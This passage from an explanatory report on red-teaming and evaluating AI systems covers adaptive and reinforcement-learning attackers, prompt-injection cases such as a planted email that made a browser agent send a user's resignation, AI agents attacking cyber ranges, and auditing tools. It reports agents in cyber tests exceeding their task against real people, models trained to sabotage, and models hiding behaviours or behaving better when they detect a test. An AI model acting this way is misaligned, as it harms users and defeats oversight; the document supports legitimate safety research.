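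Every prohibition removes some possible attacks, so the score covers only those that remain. Some prohibitions are essential, and testers have to enforce them technically as well as write them down. During 2026 AISI ran 122 tests in which AI agents attacked practice networks. It gave the agents internet access because real attackers have it, and in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work, including tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of test design. Such controls can make the simulated attacker less realistic, so testers should report them with the score. They should also keep the rules fixed during a contest, or the controllers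 may end up deciding who wins, as they did in Millennium Challenge 2002.

A single contest normally ends when the adversary succeeds or runs out of attempts. The test as a whole also needs a stopping rule, because ending it at a convenient moment biases the result. If each contest has an independent 10% chance of success, a tester who stops at the first success and divides one by the number of contests will report a success rate of about 26% on average (p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p), with p = 0.1). Fixing the number of contests in advance avoids this bias. Testers can also base the rule on precision. For example, a tool from AISI keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

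### Worst cases and likely opponents

A worst-case test measures how the system does against the strongest adversary it could face. A representative test measures how it does against the adversaries it is likely to meet, in the proportions in which it meets them. If s(a) is the success rate of adversary a, and w(a) is that adversary's share of all attacks, the two quantities are:

worst case = max over a of s(a)

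representative = Σ w(a) · s(a)

Suppose that 90% of attacks on the email assistant copy well-known messages and succeed 1% of the time. Another 9% come from persistent amateurs, who succeed 5% of the time, and the last 1% from experts who know the defences and succeed 60% of the time. The worst-case success rate is 60%, while the representative rate, averaged over all attacks, is about 2%.

The worst case matters when a single success would be intolerable or when others could easily copy it. A company should look at the worst-case figure of 60% before letting the assistant make payments without approval. The representative figure is more useful for dividing a limited budget, for example between a better filter and more staff to handle incidents.

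Both figures are hard to obtain. Testers can only set a lower bound on the worst case, because they never know whether they have found the strongest adversary. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the attack fails, a different adversary might still find one.

A representative test needs data on real attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. From these and other records they chose seven typical patterns of attack, such as phishing, to help defenders set priorities. Because they considered severity and likely benefit from AI as well as frequency, the set is not a pure sample of likely attacks. Weights based on such data also go out of date. If one of the experts in the example publishes a method, the amateurs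 will start using it and the representative figure will rise towards 60%.

### A brief for an email assistant

A company that wants to know how exposed its staff are to ordinary criminals might write this brief for the email and calendar assistant:

| Decision | Brief |
|---|---|
| Whom it stands for | A criminal outside the company who knows the user's email address |
| Goal | Learn the location of one private meeting that testers have placed in the calendar |
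| Access | Outputs only: it can send emails and invitations, and sees only what the assistant sends back |
| Knowledge | The product's public documentation |
| Attempt budget | Twenty emails per mailbox, with no practice copy of the assistant |
| Success | The location reaches an outside address without the user's approval, according to the mail log |
| Prohibited | Contacting real people, attacking the mail server, stealing passwords |
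| Stopping | Each contest ends at success or after twenty emails; the test ends after 100 mailboxes, or at once if a message escapes the test network |

If the adversary succeeds in 6 of the 100 mailboxes, the company learns that a criminal of this kind gets the location about 6% of the time, although with so few mailboxes the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 13%. The company still doesn't know how many meetings will leak in a year, because that depends on how many criminals try.

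Suppose the testers change two lines. They give the adversary a full description of the assistant's instructions and filter, and they let it rehearse with 2,000 emails on a practice copy before it sends its twenty. This time it succeeds in 60 mailboxes. The assistant is the same, but the score now measures what would happen if the design leaked to someone with time to prepare. The company might accept the 6% success rate for routine meetings but require approval for any outgoing email about a merger because of the 60%. The testers would need two more runs, each changing only one of the lines, to find out whether the knowledge or the rehearsal raised the success rate more.

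### When the AI under test is the attacker

Some evaluations reverse the roles, so that the AI system attacks and the opposing force defends. To find out whether a system could carry out a cyberattack, for example, testers instruct it to break into a practice computer network, known as a cyber range, though many ranges have no defender.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of this kind from April 2026. Anthropic's model had ten attempts, of up to 100 million tokens each, to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones. This requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model finished three times and averaged 22 steps. The network had no defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.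 In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished six out of ten attempts, again without defenders.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a network that is harder to attack because it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what they are capable of, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

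*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes other limits of the test. Automated software protected the machines, but neither people nor an AI system responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models skip an early stage of the attack. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A security team might have noticed an intruder in that time, but the test could not measure this.

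Tests suggest that active defenders can hinder attackers substantially. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges (2026)*, AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time in undefended networks and 0–55% of the time when an AI defender was present. These figures come from quite different networks, so they do not give a single estimate of the effect. In one company network, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines taken over by 45%, but did not keep the attacker out.

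A follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), reports 20 contests on two networks. The defender started 30 minutes early, because a real security team would already be in place, and both sides then operated for about five and a half hours. The attacker won if it controlled the whole domain or at least three machines, and the defender won if it held the attacker to at most one machine. The attacker won all ten contests on a company network, while all ten on a military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

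The networks may explain this split better than the defenders do. In the group's earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about 4 hours to take over a company network completely and about 48 hours to take over a military one. An attacker with less than six hours on a military network might therefore have failed even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that extra time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of options and were repeating the same scans. Running contests of the same length without a defender would show how much the defender contributed.

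There are other reasons for caution. The attacker in all 20 contests was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed fewer steps of The Last Ones than Mythos Preview did, so newer models might do better on either side. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the defender models.

The RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that useful assessments now probably need active defenders. It warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Testers should therefore write the defender a brief as detailed as an attacker's. The brief should say whom the defender represents, since a bank's security team and a small firm's only administrator are very different opponents, and it should state the defender's head start and powers. It should also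 list the services the defender has to keep running, because otherwise the defender could always win by disconnecting the network.

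## Attackers that adapt by search, conversation and human effort

An attacker can adapt to a target without any retraining. Its model's weights stay fixed, and whatever it learns goes into the text it is working from or into a stored record. Nasr and colleagues observe that most adaptive attacks repeat the same four steps, whether a program or a person carries them out. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them on the target, selects the most promising and updates the material for its next proposals:

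```
pool = a few starting candidates
until the attempt budget runs out:
    new     = PROPOSE(pool, feedback)
    results = SCORE(new)            # one query to the target per candidate
    if any result meets the definition of success: stop
    best    = SELECT(pool, new, results)
    pool, feedback = UPDATE(best, results)
```

Suppose an attacker wants the email assistant to reveal the location of a private meeting. It writes three emails per round and keeps the best two found so far. A separate model, the critic, rates from 1 to 10 how close each reply came to giving the location away. The mail log decides whether the location actually leaked. With invented scores, three rounds might go like this:

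| Round | New candidates and scores | Kept for the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 2, B: 4, C: 1 | B and A |
| 2 | D: 3, E: 6, F: 2 | E and B |
| 3 | G: 5, H: 10 (location leaked), I: 7 | None, because H succeeded |

The critic's ratings led the attacker to build on E, which gave it some of the benefit of access to scores even though it sees only replies.

### Evolutionary search

The search attack that Nasr and colleagues built uses a language model instead of random mutation. A controller program stores past candidates and draws a sample of strong and random ones each round. The language model, called the mutator, reads this sample with the scores and the target's responses, then writes eight new candidates.

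The controller divides its stored candidates into groups, sorts each group into classes by length and diversity, and keeps only the best in each class. A long, unusual candidate can survive even if a short, conventional one scores higher, which helps stop the pool from turning into variations on one idea. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler design with a single pool, and doubt the choice of algorithm matters much.

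Feedback was harder to get right. A yes-or-no score made the procedure close to random search, and the target's log-probabilities were not useful either. The researchers settled on the target's own output plus a critic's rating. At least for this kind of search, access to a model's probabilities is therefore less useful than it seems.

Each goal had a budget of 800 queries, or 100 rounds of eight, and the mutator and critic used additional compute. Successful searches were usually much shorter. Across 32 pairings of a model with a defence (or with none), the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate how many queries it takes to attack a strong target.

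Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would use the remaining queries better than one long search, since results varied widely between runs. They also saw no completely new strategies in the attacks the searches produced. The mutator seems to recombine existing methods, so it would be of little use against a target that resists all of them.

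### Attackers that read each reply

A conversational attacker, such as PAIR, revises one line of attack after each reply. It needs only the target's outputs and can work with few queries. PAIR was designed to succeed within twenty.

An attacker that adapts might succeed only because it makes many attempts. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*, using an attacker with fixed weights that tried to make a target break an instruction from its developer. The attacker made either a number of independent attempts or the same number in sequence, seeing the result of each before writing the next. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead generally grew with the number of queries. This agrees with the smaller experiment by Jain and colleagues on an attacker's memory.

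In both experiments, the target started each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. That is realistic if an attacker can open new sessions or practise on a copy of the target. Within a single conversation, however, the target's input includes the earlier messages, and a series of suspicious requests may make it more cautious. Testers should report whether the target's memory was reset between attempts.

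Conversational attackers stall when they run out of new attacks to try. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, with its weights fixed, ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. It could use what it learned on one task in others and choose which task to attempt next. On the easy tasks it kept pace with a model trained to attack, but it stalled on the harder ones while the trained model kept finding successful attacks.

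### Attackers that remember

An attacker that keeps records can use them in its next job, but their value depends on what they contain. Some systems store successful prompts, and others store general strategies or a program that generates attacks. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Hacks Agents* that if a system stores only what worked, and an old attack then fails on an updated target, testers can't tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the attack just no longer fits the target.

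Their system stores explanations instead. Before each attack, it commits to a hypothesis about why the attack should work, the condition it depends on, and what evidence would refute it. For example, it might propose that an agent will change a protected file because it never checks who owns the file. If the record of the attack shows the agent making that check, the explanation is wrong. The system keeps an explanation for reuse only after at least three confirmations, including one successful attack, and only if

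(c + 1) / (n + 2) ≥ 0.6,

where c is the number of confirmations and n is the number of conclusive tests. Three confirmations in four tests are enough (4/6 ≈ 0.67), but three in five are not (4/7 ≈ 0.57).

Mao and colleagues compared this method with five others on coding agents running three different models. After a discovery phase, each method had one attempt at each new test case, without feedback. Stored explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of the other methods. Discovery took about 68 queries per setting, compared with 97 for that method.

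Part of this lead may come from the choice of models. During discovery, the explanation-based system used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the other methods generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. The benchmarks' own published attacks, replayed without any discovery, succeeded about 37% of the time on average, more often than any of the five rival methods. On one of the three benchmarks, they also did slightly better than the stored explanations. Those attacks were written for the exact test cases, whereas the other attackers had to apply lessons from elsewhere. Even so, remembering past attacks is clearly no substitute for a new search on the target.

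An attacker's success on its practice targets does not show that its lessons will carry over to new cases. When Mao and colleagues removed a component that regularly audited the attacker's stored explanations, its success rate during discovery fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but its success rate on new cases fell by almost 18 percentage points.

### Auditors that look for unwanted behaviour

The attackers described so far try to get a specific output from the target. Developers also worry about behaviour that has no single forbidden answer, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a task. Such behaviour may appear only in certain situations, so a tester has to create the situation as well as the messages.

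In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests a target model in simulated conversations. A researcher describes a scenario in a short instruction. An auditor model then writes the target's system message, speaks as the user and makes up the results when the target tries to use a tool. A judge model scores the finished transcript.

The auditor can also rewind the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of a simulated user near the start of a manic episode who wants help with a reckless plan. If the target urges caution, the auditor can return to an earlier point and present a milder version of the plan. The auditor remembers the abandoned branch, but the target does not. By comparing the branches, the auditor can find out whether the target's caution is robust or depends on a few alarming words.

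Petri's judge also scores the quality of each audit, because the audit itself can fail. It flags repetitive conversations and cases where the auditor never set up a valid scenario. Researchers should check these scores first, because a target's good behavior in an invalid scenario doesn't count as passing the test.

The harder problem is that the target may realise it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses this with more realistic scenarios and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together they produced a median 47% drop in signs that Claude models had noticed the test. However, the more realistic scenarios hid opportunities for misbehaviour among mundane material, and some targets missed them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour in such an audit may mean only that the target didn't notice the opportunities.

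A later version, Petri 3.0, has an add-on called Dish that runs the target in the same software and with the same system prompt as in real use. Anthropic released this version when it handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make the tool independent of any AI developer. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the handover to May.

An auditor that uses more compute to make its audits realistic has less left for thorough search. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested a method in which the auditor drafts each move several times and the target model picks the most realistic draft. The researchers then showed the target an audit next to a real transcript and asked which was real. The target would choose an audit indistinguishable from a real transcript half the time. The method tripled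 the rate at which three of four targets chose the audit, though the rate stayed below 50%.

The researchers instead used a similar amount of computation to let the auditor rewind and explore different branches, usually eight or nine. The target's behaviour in the worst branch was more concerning than in the polished audits, but the branches were less realistic. Exploring more branches works better for finding as many problems as possible, but realism matters more when testers suspect that the target behaves well only because it recognises the test.

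Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has taken another approach with what it calls investigator agents. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a model to take a description of a behaviour and produce varied prompts likely to cause it. In statistical terms, the investigator approximates

p(prompt | behaviour) ∝ p(behaviour | prompt) · p(prompt).

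The first factor on the right favours prompts that work, and the second favours prompts that are plausible in themselves. This investigator adapts mostly during training, when the target's responses shape the investigator's weights, whereas Petri's auditor branches during an audit. Developers run the search once and can then generate prompts with little compute, but they may have to train the investigator again when the target changes.

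Other tools fall between broad exploration and a single fixed goal. Anthropic's Bloom generates many tests of one behaviour that a researcher specifies. Anthropic advises reporting the configuration with any Bloom score, because the configuration determines which tests Bloom generates. A method listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* searches for categories of user request that reliably make a model act out of character. A category is more useful to a developer than a single bad prompt because it indicates what to fix.

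Automated auditors still miss a lot. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of its audit process on three models it had trained to sabotage the company. The automated auditor identified only one of them. A person who read some of the transcripts supplied the evidence needed to catch the other two. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) now gives researchers a larger set of known cases to practise on, with 56 models that have hidden behaviours they don't disclose when asked.

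### People against programs

People run the four-step loop by hand. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each participant wrote text that an AI agent would encounter while using a tool, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the text. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep refining an attack after it worked.

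The researchers could compare these participants with their evolutionary search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

This comparison gives people an advantage because it sets a crowd against a single run of an automated search in each scenario. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success in a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), even though nearly all of them would fail. Nasr and colleagues expect that restarting the search several times would have helped considerably.

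The results for individuals were much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. They also did not know which defence they faced, if any, whereas the search received the confidence scores of any filter it was attacking.

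Success rates per submission do not solve the problem. When participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of their submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with one. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so it is more likely that the people who attempted the two versions differed in skill or had practised on one before trying the other.

Instructions may also explain some of the difference between people and programs. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), instructions for people tend to be longer and more specific to a field, and they draw on the participants' expertise. Some instructions for AI attackers tell the model to act as an expert but barely explain what kind, so an AI attacker's poor results may be due to its instructions.

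More recent evidence favours automation. In a competition reported by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), people attacked AI agents through material the agents read. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Every model failed against at least one. Wallace and colleagues later had AI attackers write new attacks for scenarios from this competition, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the average for people when limited to one attack that it could not test first, and much better when it could query the target beforehand. A version trained to attack, GPT-Red, did best. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the trained attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

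The 13% figure for people is an average over attacks by participants of very mixed ability, whereas the earlier study by Nasr and colleagues credited people with a scenario if anyone succeeded. Pooling the results that way would give a higher figure, perhaps much higher. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries. AISI provides some independent support for the trend, reporting that an automated method beat an Anthropic defence against which people had achieved only one full success in over 3,700 hours.

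These results suggest that automated attackers have overtaken the average human competitor in scenarios that someone else has set up. It is still unclear whether they also beat the best people. To find out, researchers would have to give both sides the same information, feedback and number of queries per scenario, and compare a team of people with an equal number of independent automated runs.

### Choosing an attacker

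The choice depends mainly on what the testers want to learn and how many queries they can afford:

| Situation | Suitable attacker | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only, and a few dozen queries per goal | Conversational attacker | Repeated variations on one failed idea |
| Graded feedback, and hundreds of queries per goal | Evolutionary search in several separate runs | A critic whose scores no longer rise |
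| Frequent new versions of the same product | Attacker with a memory, followed by a fresh search | Old attacks that fail for unknown reasons |
| Broad concern about behaviour, with no fixed goal | Auditor that can rewind | A target that notices the test or misses the bait |
| One behaviour to study in depth | Bloom or an investigator agent | Results that depend on how testers described the behaviour |
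| An unfamiliar kind of system, or a decision with high stakes | Skilled people supported by automated attackers | Uneven effort across scenarios |

Access to the target's weights makes little difference to this choice, because Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Testers with full access can run a private copy of the target, which makes queries cheap and lets them reset the target each time.

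With 800 queries for one goal, four separate searches of 200 would probably work better than a single long one, because most searches levelled off early. People cost more per attempt, and the competition's prizes alone came to about $500 for each of its 40 challenges. It therefore makes sense to run the automated attackers first and have people concentrate on the goals those attackers fail to achieve, and on situations that no test covers yet.

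## Training an attacker with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes an attacker better at attacking before it starts a new job, but the training takes many attempts. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used 36,864 attacks to train each of three attackers.

### One round of training

Suppose a language model is learning to make the email assistant reveal where a private meeting will take place. Each round of training has four steps:

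1. The attacker writes several emails for the same goal. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The assistant answers each email, with no memory of the others.
3. A judge gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if the location leaked and 0 if it did not.
4. The training program adjusts the attacker's weights, so that emails like the ones that scored well become more likely and the others less likely.

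The attacker then writes a new group of emails with its new weights, and the cycle repeats.

Many recent attackers learn through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each attempt against the rest of its group. ("Policy" is the technical term for how a model chooses its output.) The method gives attempt i an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + η),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

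In a group of four emails with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful email has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. Training therefore pushes the attacker strongly towards the successful email and more weakly away from each of the other three.

Training raises or lowers the probability of each token in an email, given the tokens before it. Two limits keep a lucky success from changing the attacker too much. In Tava's version, the training objective gives no extra credit for moving a token's probability more than 20% in the favoured direction within one round, and a small penalty discourages the attacker from drifting far from the original model.

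### When every attempt fails

If all four emails fail, every reward is 0 and equals the average. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the attacker learns nothing, even if one email came very close to succeeding. The same happens when all four emails succeed.

This problem, known as sparse reward, is worst against strong targets. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, a group of sixteen contains at least one success only 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Tava's attackers wrote sixteen attacks for each of 96 goals per update. At first only 39% of the groups had both successes and failures, but this share rose to 89% as the attackers improved.

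One remedy is to give partial credit. The judge might award 0.4 to an email that got the assistant to open the calendar, 0.1 to each of two emails that got a vague answer, and 0 to one that got a refusal. The advantages are then about 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1, so the attacker learns to make the assistant open the calendar even though no location has leaked yet.

Partial credit can amplify noise, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 would produce the same advantages as scores ten times as large. If four emails fail about equally badly and the judge's scores differ only by chance, the attacker learns from those differences as strongly as from real ones. The attacker may also settle for partial credit. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, Shaikh, Bastian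 and Shah (2026) trained a program to attack a simulated computer network, with rewards of 0.2 for discovering a computer, 0.5 for scanning one and 5 for breaking in. Working alone, the program spent nearly all its time looking for computers and never broke into any.

Another remedy is to start with an easier target. If the chance of success per email rises from 1% to 10%, the share of sixteen-email groups with at least one success rises from 15% to 81%. A trainer can begin with an older or less protected version of the assistant and move to the current one once the attacker succeeds regularly. Shaikh and colleagues gradually increased the difficulty of their network, but they did not train an attacker without the gradual increase for comparison, so how much this helped is unknown.

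### From toxicity classifiers to GPT-Red

After Perez and colleagues trained an attacker with a toxicity classifier in 2022, other researchers tried to stop such attackers from repeating themselves. Curiosity-driven red-teaming, published in 2024, added a reward for novelty. OpenAI observed that automated attackers tended to reuse known strategies or invent new ones that failed. Its 2024 method therefore rewarded attacks that succeeded and differed from earlier ones.

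By December 2025, OpenAI was using a trained attacker against a commercial product, the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read pages, click and type for a user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker can first send a draft attack to a simulator. The simulator returns all the reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response, and the attacker revises the draft and tries again. In one attack found this way, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

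OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, and that one new class of attacks led to a security update. It doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over most real attackers because it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, uses the same kind of rehearsal on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. For each attempt, the training program picks a task, a target model and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email. The attacker rehearses on the target and then submits a final attack. Only the final attack can earn a reward,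 and it earns none if it breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real outsider could not reach. The targets learn at the same time, as in the co-training described earlier.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red on a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The test covered only one system, but it shows that an attacker that succeeds in simulation can also succeed against a real product.

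OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message, now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. GPT-5.6 did less well against attacks hidden in material it reads, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of them in tests that used especially strong attacks or kinds of task kept out of training. A trained attacker can therefore stop being a useful measure of a target's weaknesses once the developer has trained the target against it.

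### Goals the attacker has not practised

Testers keep thinking of new goals, so an attacker is more useful if it can also pursue goals it wasn't trained on. Researchers at NVIDIA examined this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. Given a short description of a goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The researchers trained the attacker, a small model called Qwen3-8B, on about 36,000 instructions assembled from this material.

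Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had practiced, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. A version trained against a different target reached 38% on the new goals. That version did not rank first in validation, which used only familiar goals, so a tester choosing in advance would have picked the version that reached 29%.

The drop from 85% to 29% is hard to interpret because the two sets of figures come from different judges. A language model judged the familiar goals by answering the five questions, while the researchers judged the new goals with pattern-matching programs from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. These programs miss some successes, such as harmful code in a programming language they do not recognise, and can count some refusals as successes. Every attacker scored zero on a few new goals because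 the instructions no longer matched what the program was built to detect.

Some of the drop is probably real. Success on familiar goals kept improving through three passes over the training data, while success on some new goals peaked earlier, a typical sign of overfitting. Trainers can watch for this by testing on goals kept out of training, and can stop when success on them begins to fall.

GPT-Red seems to have transferred much better, since it achieved its 84% success rate on scenarios and goals unlike those in its training. It also had a far stronger starting model, more computation, a wider range of practice tasks and the chance to rehearse on the target. Comparing the two studies cannot show which of these advantages mattered most.

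### Learning during the attack

Training normally ends before the test begins, but *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker keep learning while it works on a single goal. The attacker makes a group of attempts, updates a small set of added weights, and uses the updated weights to write the next group. When it finishes with a goal, it discards the added weights and starts again from the original model.

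A tester pursuing one goal needs a single success, so a high average is of little use. Red-TTT therefore replaces the usual GRPO advantage with

Aᵢ = softmax(β·r)ᵢ − 1/n,

where n is the number of attempts in the comparison. The softmax converts the rewards into positive shares that add up to 1, and a larger β gives more of the total to the best attempt. With rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, ordinary GRPO encourages both of the first two attempts (advantages of 1.23 and 0.74). With β = 10, the new formula encourages only the best one (0.63) and discourages even the runner-up (−0.13). Red-TTT raises β from round to round, so the attacker explores broadly at first and concentrates on its best idea later. It also keeps the best attempts from earlier rounds in the comparison, and the judge gives partial credit so that rounds without a success are still informative.

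Hu and colleagues controlled for the number of attempts by giving a frozen copy of the same attacker the same 120 attempts per goal, each made independently. They repeated this comparison for three types of attacker and four target models. On average, the frozen attackers succeeded on 55.9% of goals and the learning ones on 72.4%. Learning helped in all twelve pairings, by 9 to 23 percentage points.

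One of the three attackers had already gone through reinforcement learning before the test. Averaging over the four targets gives a rough comparison of learning beforehand with learning on the job:

| Attacker | Frozen during the attack | Learning during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38% | 57% |
| Model already trained to attack | 61% | 79% |

Learning during the attack brought the original model almost level with the trained one, and the two kinds of training worked well together.

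The frozen and learning attackers had the same number of attempts, but the learning attacker used more computation because it also had to update its weights. Hu and colleagues argue that attempts are what AI model providers charge for and limit. A tester with cheap access to the target could instead use the extra computation to make more attempts with the frozen attacker. In the one pairing where they checked, the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match the learning one.

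The gain also depends on several settings. In the same pairing, the learning attacker succeeded on 66% of goals and the frozen one on 49%. Using the ordinary GRPO advantage reduced the learning attacker's rate to 50%, and removing the earlier best attempts reduced it to 46%. The judge that supplied the rewards also helped decide the final scores, which could have favoured the learning attacker, but the attacker kept its lead when an independent judge scored the replies for the original model's attacks.

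PAIR and TAP, which give the attacker its previous results as text, succeeded on only about 14% and 15% of goals, far below independent attempts with the same budget. This appears to conflict with Wallace and colleagues' finding that sequential attempts work better than independent ones. The attacker's ability may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter model, which may be too weak to learn much from a long record of failures, while Wallace and colleagues used an internal OpenAI model that was probably far more capable. For a small attacker, changing the weights may be a better way to use feedback than supplying it as text.

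### A language model that plans and a program that acts

Attacking a computer network takes many small steps in the right order, and language models often lose track. Shaikh and colleagues divided the work. Every 20 steps, or after a failed action, a language model with fixed weights sets an objective, such as breaking into a particular computer. A small program trained by reinforcement learning, the controller, then picks one of ten types of action at each step. They tested this hybrid in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network with five cooperating AI defenders, and counted the episodes in which the attacker took over at least one computer:

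| Attacker | Successful episodes out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with controller | 200 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B with controller | 188 |
| QwQ-32B alone (best of 14 language models) | 60 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B alone | 13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 2 |
| Controller alone | 0 |

The controller's failure on its own is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Shaikh and colleagues designed the rewards for the hybrid and, as they acknowledge, did not adjust them for the controller alone. In the hybrid, the controller also earned 1 point for each action that matched the language model's plan and lost 0.3 for each that did not. This gave it frequent guidance that the lone controller lacked.

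It is unclear how much the language model contributed. Qwen3-1.7B is tiny and almost never succeeded alone, yet the hybrid built on it never failed. The model's plans may have helped mainly by rewarding the controller for taking steps in a sensible order, which a fixed checklist might also have done. Training a controller with such a checklist would test this. Taking over one computer is also an easy goal, and the results come from a single simulated network.

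### Loss of variety

The main defect of trained attackers is that they tend to settle on a few kinds of attack. Rewarding only success encourages this. If one type of email gets the location 30% of the time and another gets it 20% of the time, the attacker gets the most reward by always sending the first type. Testers, however, want to know about both weaknesses. If the developer fixes the first, the attacker's success rate may drop to almost nothing while the second weakness remains.

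Tava measured this narrowing in two studies from November 2026. A separate model converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each goal b, Tava averages the distance between every pair of attacks on that goal, d_b, and compares the total with that of the untrained attacker:

retention after update u = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

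In the first study, Tava trained an attacker and a target together three times, with 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the target. Retention ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Against the original target, the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

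Retention fell partly because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the final values to between 0.68 and 0.72, so most of the narrowing remains. Tava had also seen some of the results before deciding when to stop, which may make the decline look a little more certain than it is.

The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause by varying the set-up:

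| Set-up | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | Attacks that succeeded after 12 and 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained target | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50%, 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61%, 67% |
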